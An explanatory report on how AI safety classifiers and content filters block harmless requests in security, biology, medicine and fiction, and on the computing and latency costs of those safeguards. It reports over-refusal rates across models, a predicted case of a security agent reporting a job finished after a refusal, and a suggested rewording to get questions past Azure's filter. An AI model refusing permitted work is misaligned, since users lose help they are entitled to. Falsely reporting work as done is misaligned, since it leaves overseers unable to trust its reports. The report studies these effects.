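Campbell and colleagues worry most about software agents that defend a network on their own. A person who gets a refusal can explain the request again or do the work by hand. An agent may carry on without the help and report the job as finished, leaving the system exposed. Its standing instructions will probably also state that it has permission to analyse threats, and in the competition, requests with statements like that were refused more often. They didn't test any agents, but their prediction is plausible for refusals that arrive as ordinary text, which an agent could mistake for an answer. An integrator's software can more easily detect a block that returns a clear error.

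### What working professionals report

Professionals who use current models have given many examples of blocks but few figures for how often they happen. In April 2026, users filed more than 30 reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, saying that Claude Code had treated harmless content as a breach of Anthropic's usage policy, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. Such complaints had risen sharply since October 2025, and users blamed the updated classifier in the newly released Claude Opus 4.7. The flagged content included material from a cybersecurity course and prompts written in Russian. One complaint was that the API didn't recognise an exemption Anthropic had already approved.

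A single block could also disrupt the rest of a session. Security researchers said that once something in a conversation had triggered the safeguards, even a simple follow-up question could fail, forcing them to start over, PiunikaWeb reported that month. Tim Becker, one of the researchers who complained, couldn't resume several sessions of exploit development. Anthropic's later list for Fable 5 would class that work as high-risk and block it deliberately, so his objection is mainly to the policy. The student with the course material was blocked by mistake, but a count of complaints includes both cases.

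Counts of user reports are good evidence that a problem exists. A report that includes the prompt can establish that a particular harmless request failed, and a cluster of reports soon after an update is a reason to suspect the update. But the counts can't show how often the problem occurs, because nobody outside the company knows how many requests went through or how many blocked users didn't complain. Thirty reports could come from 30 blocked users who all complained, or from 3,000 of whom 1% did.

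The rise in complaints since October has the same weakness. If Claude Code gained users over those months, complaints would have grown even with an unchanged classifier. A fall in complaints wouldn't be strong evidence of fewer blocks either, since frustrated users may stop reporting them or stop using the product. People who file reports on GitHub are mostly programmers, so a hospital's security team could be blocked far more often without appearing in the count.

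Security specialists who tried Fable 5 in its first days said it switched them to a weaker model for ordinary work. Matt Suiche, a veteran of the field, said in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the switch. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the security magazine CSO that the same thing happened with his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics.

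Anthropic lists secure coding and incident response among the benign uses that the classifiers aren't supposed to block. By that standard, Suiche and Lee were describing false blocks during ordinary defensive work. Two experts testing a new model for a short time can't establish how often this happens, but they didn't need to seek out borderline cases to find the problem.

Suiche guessed that the classifier reacted to any cybersecurity vocabulary. A small anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives some reason to doubt this. Fable 5's classifier blocked none of the test's 15 multiple-choice questions on computer security, which came from a standard academic exam for AI models, though it blocked many biology questions. A filter that only looked for security terms should have blocked at least a few of the security questions.

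Fifteen questions are too few to rule out a substantial problem, however. If the classifier blocked 18% of such questions, a tester would still see no blocks in a set of 15 about one time in twenty. The model also had to reply with only a letter, which is very different from reviewing a client's code or investigating a live attack. The result is consistent with a classifier that allows discussion of security but blocks requests for practical work.

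False blocks were still occurring in November. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy ways to improve the security of a product he was working on. It found an oversight that needed a one-line fix. When he told it to make the fix, the safeguards blocked the work, even though they had let the model reveal a weakness that an attacker could use. Fixing a known, simple vulnerability is also on Anthropic's benign list.

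The same engineer complains that Claude won't help him check whether someone could adapt published attack code to use against his own service. That request is closer to exploit development, and Anthropic probably means to block it. He makes both requests to keep the same product safe, so a more accurate classifier would solve only part of his problem.

### Newer rates for Fable, GPT-6 and Codex

Anthropic has released two successors to Fable 5 since these early complaints, and reports fewer blocks with each. It gives the reductions as percentages, without saying how many blocks remain.

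The software blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the company counted 60% fewer false blocks in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1, released in September. The company also expected about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. Some of the drop in interventions may come from a rule change that now allows users to search source code for vulnerabilities. According to the system card, Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less capable model in cybersecurity.

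Cybersecurity safeguards can also interfere with work unrelated to security. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it reported the model's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult computer tasks in areas such as physics simulation, engineering design and formal proofs. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks in which an earlier, less precise version of the cybersecurity safeguards had intervened.

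The 5.1-point difference equals between three and four of the 66 tasks, or about 8% of Mythos's score. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could explain some of the gap. But the safeguards may have intervened in more tasks than the gap suggests, because the weaker fallback model could have solved some of them anyway. paddo points out that none of the listed subjects involves cybersecurity. If so, all of these interventions were false blocks. An integrator who builds a tool for engineers could lose some of the performance it pays for without ever asking a security question. Customers received a more precise classifier than the one tested, so their loss should have been smaller.

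The latest figures are for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. Penetration testing and exploit generation remain blocked.

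Anthropic's two 60% reductions can't be multiplied to conclude that 100 blocks on Fable 5 would have become 16 on Fable 5.2. The figure for Fable 5.1 covers only false blocks, while the figure for Fable 5.2 covers all cybersecurity blocks, including those Anthropic intends. The starting point is also uncertain, because July's stricter classifier had raised the number of false blocks on Fable 5 after its launch.

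Even after a 60% cut in blocked requests, a security team that used to have 50 of every 100 requests blocked would still have 20 blocked, probably too many to rely on the model during an emergency. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.2 covered its own applications, including Claude Code, so an integrator using the API with a long system prompt might see a different improvement. If Anthropic compared live traffic, some of the drop could also have come from specialists who had gained access to Mythos or stopped asking Fable for help.

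Comparable rates for OpenAI's GPT-6 models, or for its coding agent Codex, do not appear to be public. OpenAI's favourable result for GPT-6 Astra covers only refusals by the model itself, so it would not include cases where a classifier blocks a Codex user's security fix.

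## Harmless requests blocked in medicine, biology and fiction

Anthropic sorted security requests into four categories and tried to let the safest through. But it blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, knowing this would frustrate people with harmless questions.

Anthropic said in August that it made the decision because Fable 5 could outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks, and its assessments showed that the model could give a weapons developer capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. The company said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

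Harmless and dangerous requests are also hard to tell apart in biology. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. That work was toxin research, and a request for help with it would look that way.

### Fable 5 at launch

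The anonymous tester who got 15 computer-security questions past Fable 5's classifier had much less success with biology. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* covers 120 multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
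| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Fable 5's classifier blocked, among others, a question about natural selection in giraffes and one about which senses detect chemicals.

The tester stresses that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, but the difference could be luck. Only four of the 30 questions in those two subjects got through, and if the true block rates were equal, all four would be in virology about one time in twenty. Still, all 15 school biology questions were blocked, which is enough to conclude that the classifier was stopping most questions in that subject, probably more than four in five, and that it was blocking by subject, largely regardless of danger.

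Companies that test AI models had similar trouble. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 fell back in about 8% of Artificial Analysis's tasks, mostly on science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

The classifier could also stop work that only mentioned biology. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes trying to convert a program called salmon into another programming language. Patro's genomics laboratory maintains salmon, which uses sequencing data to estimate how active each gene is. Patro wrote a detailed plan and submitted it on launch day. Fable 5's safeguards rejected it immediately and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. The task was software engineering, though the plan presumably contained many genetics terms. Opus models had already handled similar conversions for the laboratory fairly smoothly,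 so Patro mainly lost the chance to find out whether Fable 5 was better.

### What the August update released

Anthropic trains its biology classifier on data generated from a "constitution", a set of rules that separates allowed from blocked content. Over several weeks, the company rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from internal and external experts. It then generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. This revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing.

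The update mostly helped the general public. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or teach them biology with far fewer interruptions, and health professionals could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

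An 85% cut in biology fallbacks can therefore leave researchers with as many as before. Suppose, for illustration, that of every 100 fallbacks before the update, 88 came from everyday health and school questions and 12 from researchers. Removing 85 of the 88 and none of the 12 would produce the reported figure.

Little seems to have changed for researchers since then. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, it reported a 60% reduction in blocks, but that figure was for cybersecurity. Anthropic's help page for Fable models, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, covers Fable 5.2 and dates the biology classifier's update to 6 August. It says that a large fraction of dual-use queries, now explicitly including drug design, still fall back to Opus 5, and it advises against using Fable models for professional biology. Biomedical organisations can instead apply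 for the less restricted Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The August update reached Anthropic's own apps and platform first, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. For a while, two integrators using the same model through different platforms could have had very different block rates.

Anthropic lists biology among the categories in which its false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026, but doesn't give the rates. A virologist might be blocked more often than this suggests, because Anthropic blocks dual-use virology on purpose and wouldn't normally count those blocks as false positives.

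### Protein design across 19 models

The most detailed measurements of blocked biology requests predate Fable 5. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues) tested 19 models on 141 requests about computational protein design, sending each request five times. The requests came in sets of three that shared a task but differed in the protein involved. One set asked for a new protein that would bind tightly to a target. The target was EGFR, a human protein, in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of restricted agents in the dual-use version.

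The researchers also wrote 15 plainly harmful requests, which asked for help making something more dangerous and mentioned no protective purpose. The table covers some of the models and gives the share of requests each one refused. It counts blocks as refusals because the test measured whatever each company's service returned.

| Model | Benign | Dual-use | Plainly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
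| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Thirteen of the 19 models refused 6% or less of the benign requests. Several of those, including Mistral's, refused almost nothing of any kind, so their low rates don't show that they can tell benign requests from harmful ones. Grok and Gemini, however, refused nearly every plainly harmful request while answering almost all the benign ones.

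That weakens but doesn't refute the argument that a safe model has to turn away ordinary protein designers. Anthropic worries most about skilled attackers who disguise dangerous tasks as routine research, and the 15 harmful requests were not disguised. A classifier with a narrow margin could pass this test and still miss disguised requests from a skilled attacker.

Anthropic's models provide clearer evidence of waste. Opus 4.7 refused benign requests more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, which already refused every dual-use request. Weidener and colleagues summarise this with Youden's J, which here is the share of dual-use requests refused minus the share of benign requests refused. It fell from 0.667 for Opus 4.6 to 0.234 for Opus 4.7.

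A model's Youden's J rises when it refuses dual-use requests, even though those requests also described legitimate research. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote. Grok had the highest J, at 0.787, but a scientist working on antitoxins would have got far more help from Gemini.

The Anthropic refusals seem more likely to come from a filter than from the models themselves. Of 2,223 refusals, 99.8% cited safety policy as the main reason. When Weidener and colleagues tried different system prompts on a smaller set of requests, Anthropic's refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three models from other companies changed by 27 to 87 points. An integrator may be able to reduce over-refusal in some models by rewriting the system prompt, but that probably won't work with Anthropic's safeguards.

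Refusal rates also varied widely by type of task. Even for harmless human proteins, the four Anthropic models together refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. Software agents that run a whole design process are especially vulnerable to refusals, since one at any step can stop the process.

These rates apply to protein designers, and biologists in general may be refused less often. The researchers generated the requests from templates and public databases, so a working scientist's questions could be messier and contain more context. The researchers work for one company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had run into such refusals themselves before building the test.

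### Two medical tools on Azure

Anthropic's biology classifier is meant to detect dangerous knowledge, while the adjustable filters on Microsoft's Azure are meant to detect offensive or upsetting content, and patients often bring up upsetting things.

Rota (2026), in *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction*, describes a voice assistant that uses government sources to answer the public's questions about vaccination. It could answer "Are vaccines safe?" and "Do they contain poisons?" But when someone said "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?", Azure returned an error and the assistant could not answer. The same thing happened in several healthcare bots.

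The system prompt told the model to stay factual, avoid debate and refer people to health professionals where appropriate. These instructions couldn't help if, as Rota reports, the filter stopped the request before the model answered. The filter had only the question to judge, without an answer that could have shown the exchange was harmless.

A Microsoft moderator replied that the filter is conservative by default and sometimes blocks safe input, and that simpler or clearer wording might help. That advice suits a developer who writes the prompts, but not Rota, whose callers choose their own words.

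A volunteer on the same forum suggested a cleverer workaround, in which the integrator's software would detect questions about misinformation and reword them neutrally before sending them to Azure. For example, it could turn a question about autism claims into a request for a public-health explanation of them. This might work, but the integrator would have to build and test another component, and a bad rewrite could lead the model to answer a question the caller didn't ask.

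Nobody in the exchange established why the filter reacted. The volunteer thought it treats vaccine misinformation as a high-risk subject, but misinformation isn't one of the four categories in Azure's adjustable filters. The question about poisons got through, although it also refers to a familiar false claim. Rota's post doesn't include the detailed filter results that could have identified the category.

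*Handling Content Filters for generating SOAP Notes for a Medical Use Case* (Elhanafy, 2025) describes building a tool that transcribes doctors' appointments and turns them into structured clinical notes. Patients sometimes tell their doctors about violence or self-harm. Elhanafy had set the self-harm filter to its least strict level, but a run could still end incomplete when a patient said something the filter rated as high severity.

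Even Azure's most permissive ordinary setting blocks text that severe. The appointment note will probably be complete if a patient mentions feeling low, but it may not be if the patient describes a suicide plan, which is when a doctor would most want a record.

In both cases the filter scores the topic, while the tool's task is to handle that topic safely. In a general chatbot, severe text is a reasonable warning sign, because graphic talk of self-harm may mean that something is going wrong. In a clinic, a more serious disclosure makes the note more necessary. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because even a high one blocks notes about the patients in most danger. The filter would need to detect that the words are a patient's and that the model is only recording them.

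Rota's post gives pairs of similar questions, some of which fail every time, so another developer could check the claim. Elhanafy's post describes unstable behaviour but includes no transcript. Neither post gives a failure rate.

### How often models refuse clinical prompts

Models very rarely refuse ordinary medical questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on 400 open-ended questions in each of nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them, or about two in 3,600, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44%, or about 16 questions, 14 of them in Swahili or Zulu. None of the four models refused a question in English, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed these refusals.

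*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) points to the opposite fault, that models refuse too little. It gave models false medical evidence and found no refusals in the 1,600 answers checked, even where the question was potentially hazardous. Another AI model did the checking, and the researchers agreed with its judgements in the 100 cases they read themselves.

Models refuse harmless requests more often when they control a robot. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on instructions for a robot that cares for patients. On average they refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, although 44 of the models refused fewer than 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%. Models that refused more harmless instructions were no better at refusing harmful ones, so the extra refusals don't seem to have improved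 safety.

The gap between 0.06% and 33.5% may exist because a robot's wrong action could hurt someone immediately, while a person has time to check a wrong fact in a chat. Some of the gap could also come from differences in the models and definitions the tests used.

The term "over-refusal" can mislead. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) studies how models check treatment recommendations for molecular tumour boards, the specialist panels that match cancer treatments to a patient's genetic results. It uses "clinical over-refusal" for any failure to label a recommendation as partly supported, including when the model is too lenient, so a high rate doesn't mean that doctors are getting no answers. It also cites an earlier benchmark, CARES, as showing that models can refuse safe medical prompts and comply with harmful ones.

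None of these tests covers the problem that Rota and Elhanafy describe. The tests use exam-style questions, written instructions or treatment recommendations, whereas the Azure tools had to process whatever patients said aloud. The closest measurement for Fable's classifier is that it blocked 8 of 15 college-medicine questions at launch, but the August update has made that figure obsolete.

### Why fiction sets off filters

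A threat in a thriller can use the same words as a real one. The context makes it fiction, but that context may be many pages earlier in the manuscript, in a system prompt, or obvious only to the writer. A classifier that is given only a short passage can miss that context.

A provider can't assume a request is safe because it is labeled as fiction, since a working poison recipe still works when a character recites it. Most fiction doesn't need that much detail. Readers of a murder mystery, for example, want to know who the poisoner is and seldom need the dose. But a filter triggered by the subject of poisoning will block harmless stories as well as working recipes.

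Training can also make the model itself confuse harmless requests with harmful ones. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmful ones paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to reject more than 90% of harmful requests, but the refusal rate for requests that only sounded harmful also rose above 20%. One such request is "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program.

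Their explanation starts from a general fact about training. When a developer trains a model to give response *y* to prompt *x*, the model also becomes more likely to give *y* to another prompt *x′*. The change is roughly proportional to how similar the model finds the two prompts:

Δ*P*(*y* | *x′*) ∝ *K*(*x′*, *x*)

*K* measures how much training the model on prompt *x* also changes its output for prompt *x′*. If *K* is near zero, training on one prompt barely changes the output for the other. Lu and colleagues found that *K* was high throughout training between harmful requests and harmless ones that sounded like them, so each refusal the model learned also made it more likely to refuse similar harmless requests.

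Adding an earlier stage of training that pushes harmful and harmless requests apart reduced the spillover, and the models kept most of their safety afterwards. The experiments didn't include stories, but a fictional murder plot is presumably close to a real one on the same measure. A provider's external classifier also learns from examples, so it probably has a similar problem.

### What the measurements of fiction show

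Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, come closest to measuring the effect on fiction. Their test of single prompts includes 35 harmless role-playing requests, such as asking how a mage could assassinate someone with dream magic. The results varied enormously:

| Model | Role-playing requests refused outright |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 35 |
| Llama 3.3 | 3 of 35 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 13 of 35 |
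| Qwen2-VL | 17 of 35 |

DeepSeek-Coder specialises in programming and Qwen2-VL in images, so few novelists would have chosen either. The two general-purpose models refused much less often. DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% of the full set of 340 harmless prompts and Llama refused 5.4%, including partial refusals. The published refusal rates for Qwen2-VL conflict, with 57.2% in the text and about 27% in the breakdown by type of prompt. The breakdown is more believable because its entries roughly add up to its total.

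Models did worse in longer exchanges. Yuan and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios, including magical worlds and games, with 20 prompts for each. Every prompt was safe within its scenario, though many would look unsafe on their own. DeepSeek-R1 complied fully with just over 60% of the prompts on average, while Qwen2-VL refused about 70%.

The design of this test may exaggerate the problem. According to the paper, the model received the scenario only with the opening prompt, and each later prompt came with up to four of the model's recent answers. By the twentieth prompt, the input may no longer have included the statement that the events took place in a magical world. A writing tool might do considerably better if it kept the scenario in its system prompt, or just as badly if it cut old text to save money.

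All four models are open-weight, and the tests measured the models' own refusals. They did not measure how often a provider's filters would block a published novelist's requests to a leading model through an API in late 2026, and there seems to be no good public figure for that.

User complaints supply some of the missing evidence, but not reliably. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects reports that followed a late-August update to Google's Gemini app. Users said the app stopped role-play and stories that mentioned blood or injury, and sometimes suggested a crisis helpline instead. One user said it treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. The app's Google Play rating reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

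The drop in ratings is consistent with the complaints but doesn't establish their cause. Google's release notes mentioned the latest advances from its models, so reviewers may also have disliked other changes. The AI Downside, an anonymous blog that campaigns against AI's faults, is careless in places. It dates one user's 26-case test of the filters to both 9 August and 9 September, the day after the article appeared.

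This was also a consumer app, without the safety settings that Google offers developers. Only one of the blog's claims concerns developers. They said that answers disappeared partway through in AI Studio, Google's site for building with its models, even with safety set to "Block none". The AI Downside takes this to mean that Google was overriding their choice, but the cause could equally have been the fixed layer of checks, which that setting never controlled.

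### What a false block costs in each field

A false block does the most immediate harm in medicine. Someone who asks whether a vaccine causes autism and gets an error message may decide that the health service is dodging the question. If the software blocks a clinical note, the doctor has heard the patient and can still write the note by hand. The danger is greater if the software saves an incomplete record without a warning and the next doctor relies on it.

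When a harmless biology request is blocked, the user usually still gets an answer from a weaker model. A student asking about giraffes loses almost nothing, but a laboratory loses the difference between Fable and Opus 5 every day, on the work that matters most to it. If this delays a treatment, the patients who needed it will never know that a classifier was involved, so they won't complain to the provider.

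When a filter blocks fiction, writers mostly lose time. They can rephrase the scene, write it themselves or try another model, and nobody's health depends on the result. Some Gemini users, however, reported losing whole conversations after one flagged message. When writers soften a story to get it past the filter, that loss goes uncounted because no error is recorded.

The benefits of blocking differ just as much. Blocking harmless virology requests along with dangerous ones may keep a capable model from someone trying to start an epidemic, and a provider could reasonably accept frustrating many biologists in exchange. The benefit is much less clear when Azure's filter blocks a clinical note, because the note records what the patient has already told the doctor and gives neither of them a new means of doing harm.

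## Delay, computing cost and paying for blocked requests

Blocks affect some customers far more than others, but a provider's checks run on everybody's requests, including the ones they let through. The checks use computing power, which the provider pays for and may pass on in its prices, and they can make users wait. A check that uses more computing power doesn't always cause a longer wait. For example, a classifier that runs on separate hardware while the main model writes uses extra computing power but may not delay the answer. A short check uses little, but the user still has to wait if the service holds back the finished answer until the check ends.

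### How Anthropic cut the computing cost

The most detailed public figures concern Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for blocking requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built an early prototype's classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also the model being guarded. The prototype resisted attacks well but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic acknowledged when it announced the work in February 2025 that the prototype was also expensive to run.

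The improved version used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers. Sharma and colleagues calculated this figure from prices and didn't measure delay. They sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai and counted the tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers charge for. The average prompt had about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600. They priced the two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers, at Anthropic's API rates.

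Prompts therefore made up 97% of what the classifiers read, and the overhead would be different for a customer with a different mix. Let *N* be the number of tokens in the prompt, *M* the number in the answer, and *r* the classifier's price per input token as a fraction of the main model's. If the main model's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens, a typical ratio for Anthropic, then:

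overhead ≈ *r*(*N* + *M*) / (*N* + 5*M*)

An overhead of 23.7% on the average exchange implies that *r* is about 0.27. For a customer whose prompts and answers are equally long, the same classifiers would add about 9%. They add proportionally more overhead to a tool that reads long contracts than to one that writes long stories from short prompts.

The 2025 version's 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals was not statistically significant, but its rules covered only chemical weapons. The same methods produced a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic when the rules covered the wider set of weapons.

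In the next version, checking each answer together with its prompt raised the cost of the safeguards by half. Cunningham and colleagues then cut the cost substantially by having a smaller language model read all traffic first and pass only about 10% of it to the larger one. The smaller model accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost.

Replacing it with a probe removed nearly all of that. The probe multiplies each of the main model's internal numbers by a learned weight and turns the total into a probability:

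*p*(harmful) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of numbers from inside the model, *w* and *b* are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

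A probe that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm, and a single alarm can stop an answer. To make one odd word less likely to trigger the probe, the researchers trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens and used a running average in operation. The table compares the finished system with its predecessors. One attack got substantial answers to more than five of eight harmful test questions, which is a serious weakness.

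| System | Cost of the safeguards (previous generation = 100) | Live requests flagged | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Prompt and answer checked together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the compute used by the previous safeguards, not by the main model. If those safeguards had added 23.7% to the main model's compute, the new ones would add about 0.8%. That fits Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which reports an overhead of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The same language-model classifier would add a larger percentage to a model that needs less compute.

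Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, but that compares two different measures. The original figure was a 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals over a model with no classifiers, while the 0.05% is the share of all requests the new system flagged on live traffic. The table gives the share of requests flagged for both generations, and on that measure the drop from the previous generation is about a third. The two intermediate systems flagged fewer requests than the final one, so the last big reduction in computing power may have caused a few extra blocks for customers.

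The system that uses less computing power doesn't seem to be weaker. Attackers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. They would have found three or four at the previous generation's rate. With numbers that small, some of the improvement could be luck.

The change could matter a great deal to customers or not at all, depending on how Anthropic sets its prices. If prices followed computing cost, safeguards would account for about $1,900 of a $10,000 monthly bill at a 23.7% overhead and about $100 at a 1% overhead. Anthropic doesn't list safeguards separately in its prices. The published overheads cover only the weapons classifiers, and Fable models have others, including one for cybersecurity.

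### Where the waiting comes from

Microsoft's *Performance and latency* gives a simple formula for how long an answer takes:

total time = time to first token + (time between tokens × number of tokens)

If a model takes 0.5 seconds to start and 0.02 seconds per token, a 500-token answer takes 10.5 seconds. But if the text streams, the user can start reading after half a second.

If the model can't start until a check on the prompt finishes, the check delays every response. An extra 0.2 seconds would hardly bother someone in a chat, but a software agent that makes 200 requests one after another would lose 40 seconds. A provider could avoid this delay by letting the model start during the check and discarding its text if the prompt fails.

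Checks on the answer mostly delay the first words. If the service in this example collects 50 tokens before each check, and each check takes 0.1 seconds, the first text appears after about 1.6 seconds instead of 0.5. The last text arrives only about 0.1 seconds late, because the model keeps generating text during the earlier checks. If the service holds back the whole answer, as OpenAI sometimes does, the user sees nothing for 10.6 seconds.

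Anthropic's 2025 system avoided holding answers back for long by estimating at every token whether the full answer would turn out to be harmful, so it could stop the stream at any point. It can stop an answer too late, after harmful information has already got out. Sharma and colleagues found that this happened in about 1.2% of 10,000 answers to attempted jailbreaks.

### Showing text before the filter has checked it

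Azure lets integrators avoid waiting for its content filter if they accept that it may stop a response late. By default, Azure collects text in chunks and checks each chunk before releasing it. With the asynchronous filter, it sends every token immediately and checks the text afterwards. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, this removes all filtering delay, but a warning can arrive up to about 1,000 characters after the offending text.

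In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter flags a stretch of nearly 1,000 characters as protected material. Azure ends the stream, but it has already sent the text to the application. Microsoft advises integrators who choose this mode to write code that can remove text from the screen. It also warns that its promise to defend customers against copyright claims may not cover material flagged late.

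Microsoft suggests the asynchronous filter for internal developer tools and creative writing, and the default filter for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. The asynchronous filter would suit a novelist's writing tool, since a few improper sentences that disappear from the screen do little harm. It would work less well for a voice assistant, which can't take back words it has spoken, or for software that acts on each piece of text as it arrives.

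The filter blocks the same content in both modes. If the text appears before the check finishes, a doctor whose clinical note contains a patient's account of self-harm could still lose the rest of the note, but slightly later. Amazon Web Services offers the same choice for the guardrails on its Bedrock platform and also waits for the check by default, according to its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

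### The missing measurements

Providers acknowledge the delay but don't say how many milliseconds it adds. Microsoft writes that content filtering increases latency, and suggests that customers with low-risk uses consider turning filters off to gain speed. It advertised "significant latency improvements" when it announced the asynchronous filter. AWS says that its default mode "introduces some latency". Sharma and colleagues listed low latency among the requirements for a practical safeguard, but the overhead they reported was computing cost.

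Developers have noticed delays but can't be certain what caused them. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the AI SDK programming toolkit, describes Azure's text as arriving slowly "and in big chunks" and says users recommend trying the asynchronous filter. In *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer switched to that filter and said the model began responding at "lightning speed".

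Another developer had the same symptoms from a different cause. In *Azure GPT4o stream sends chunks at once in a short time*, 김세형 (2024) described pauses of one to two seconds between bursts of text. The pauses continued with the content filter off and stopped when the developer moved to a higher tier of the gateway that carried the traffic. A slow stream is therefore weak evidence of a slow filter. Longer answers and busy servers also add time.

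An Azure customer could measure the filter's delay by sending the same prompts in both modes and comparing when the first text arrives. Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can't do this for the cybersecurity and biology classifiers, because those safeguards are mandatory and customers have no unfiltered version of the same service for comparison.

### What a retry does to the average

The longest waits probably occur when blocked requests are retried on a second model. When Anthropic's API handles the fallback and the block comes before any output, the user sees nothing until the second model starts responding. Anthropic notes that the wait for the first data therefore includes the failed attempt.

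Suppose that a normal answer takes 4 seconds. The provider blocks 3% of requests after 1 second, and the fallback model then takes 5 seconds to answer. The average time is:

0.97 × 4 + 0.03 × (1 + 5) = 4.06 seconds

The average wait rises by only 0.06 seconds, or 1.5%, but each affected user waits 6 seconds instead of the usual 4. Integrators often also track the time within which 95% of requests finish, but that would still be 4 seconds here, so it wouldn't show the blocks either.

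Without a fallback, the figures would be even more misleading. The blocked 3% of requests would end after 1 second with no answer, which would lower the average to 3.91 seconds and make the service appear faster because it failed more often.

The 3% is an assumption, but it's in a plausible range for mixed work. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* reports that fallback models wrote roughly 4% of the output tokens when the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5.1. That figure comes from benchmark traffic and is a share of tokens rather than requests. For a security firm that had 40% of its requests blocked, the average in the example would rise to 4.8 seconds, and the firm would get the weaker model's answers to all the blocked requests.

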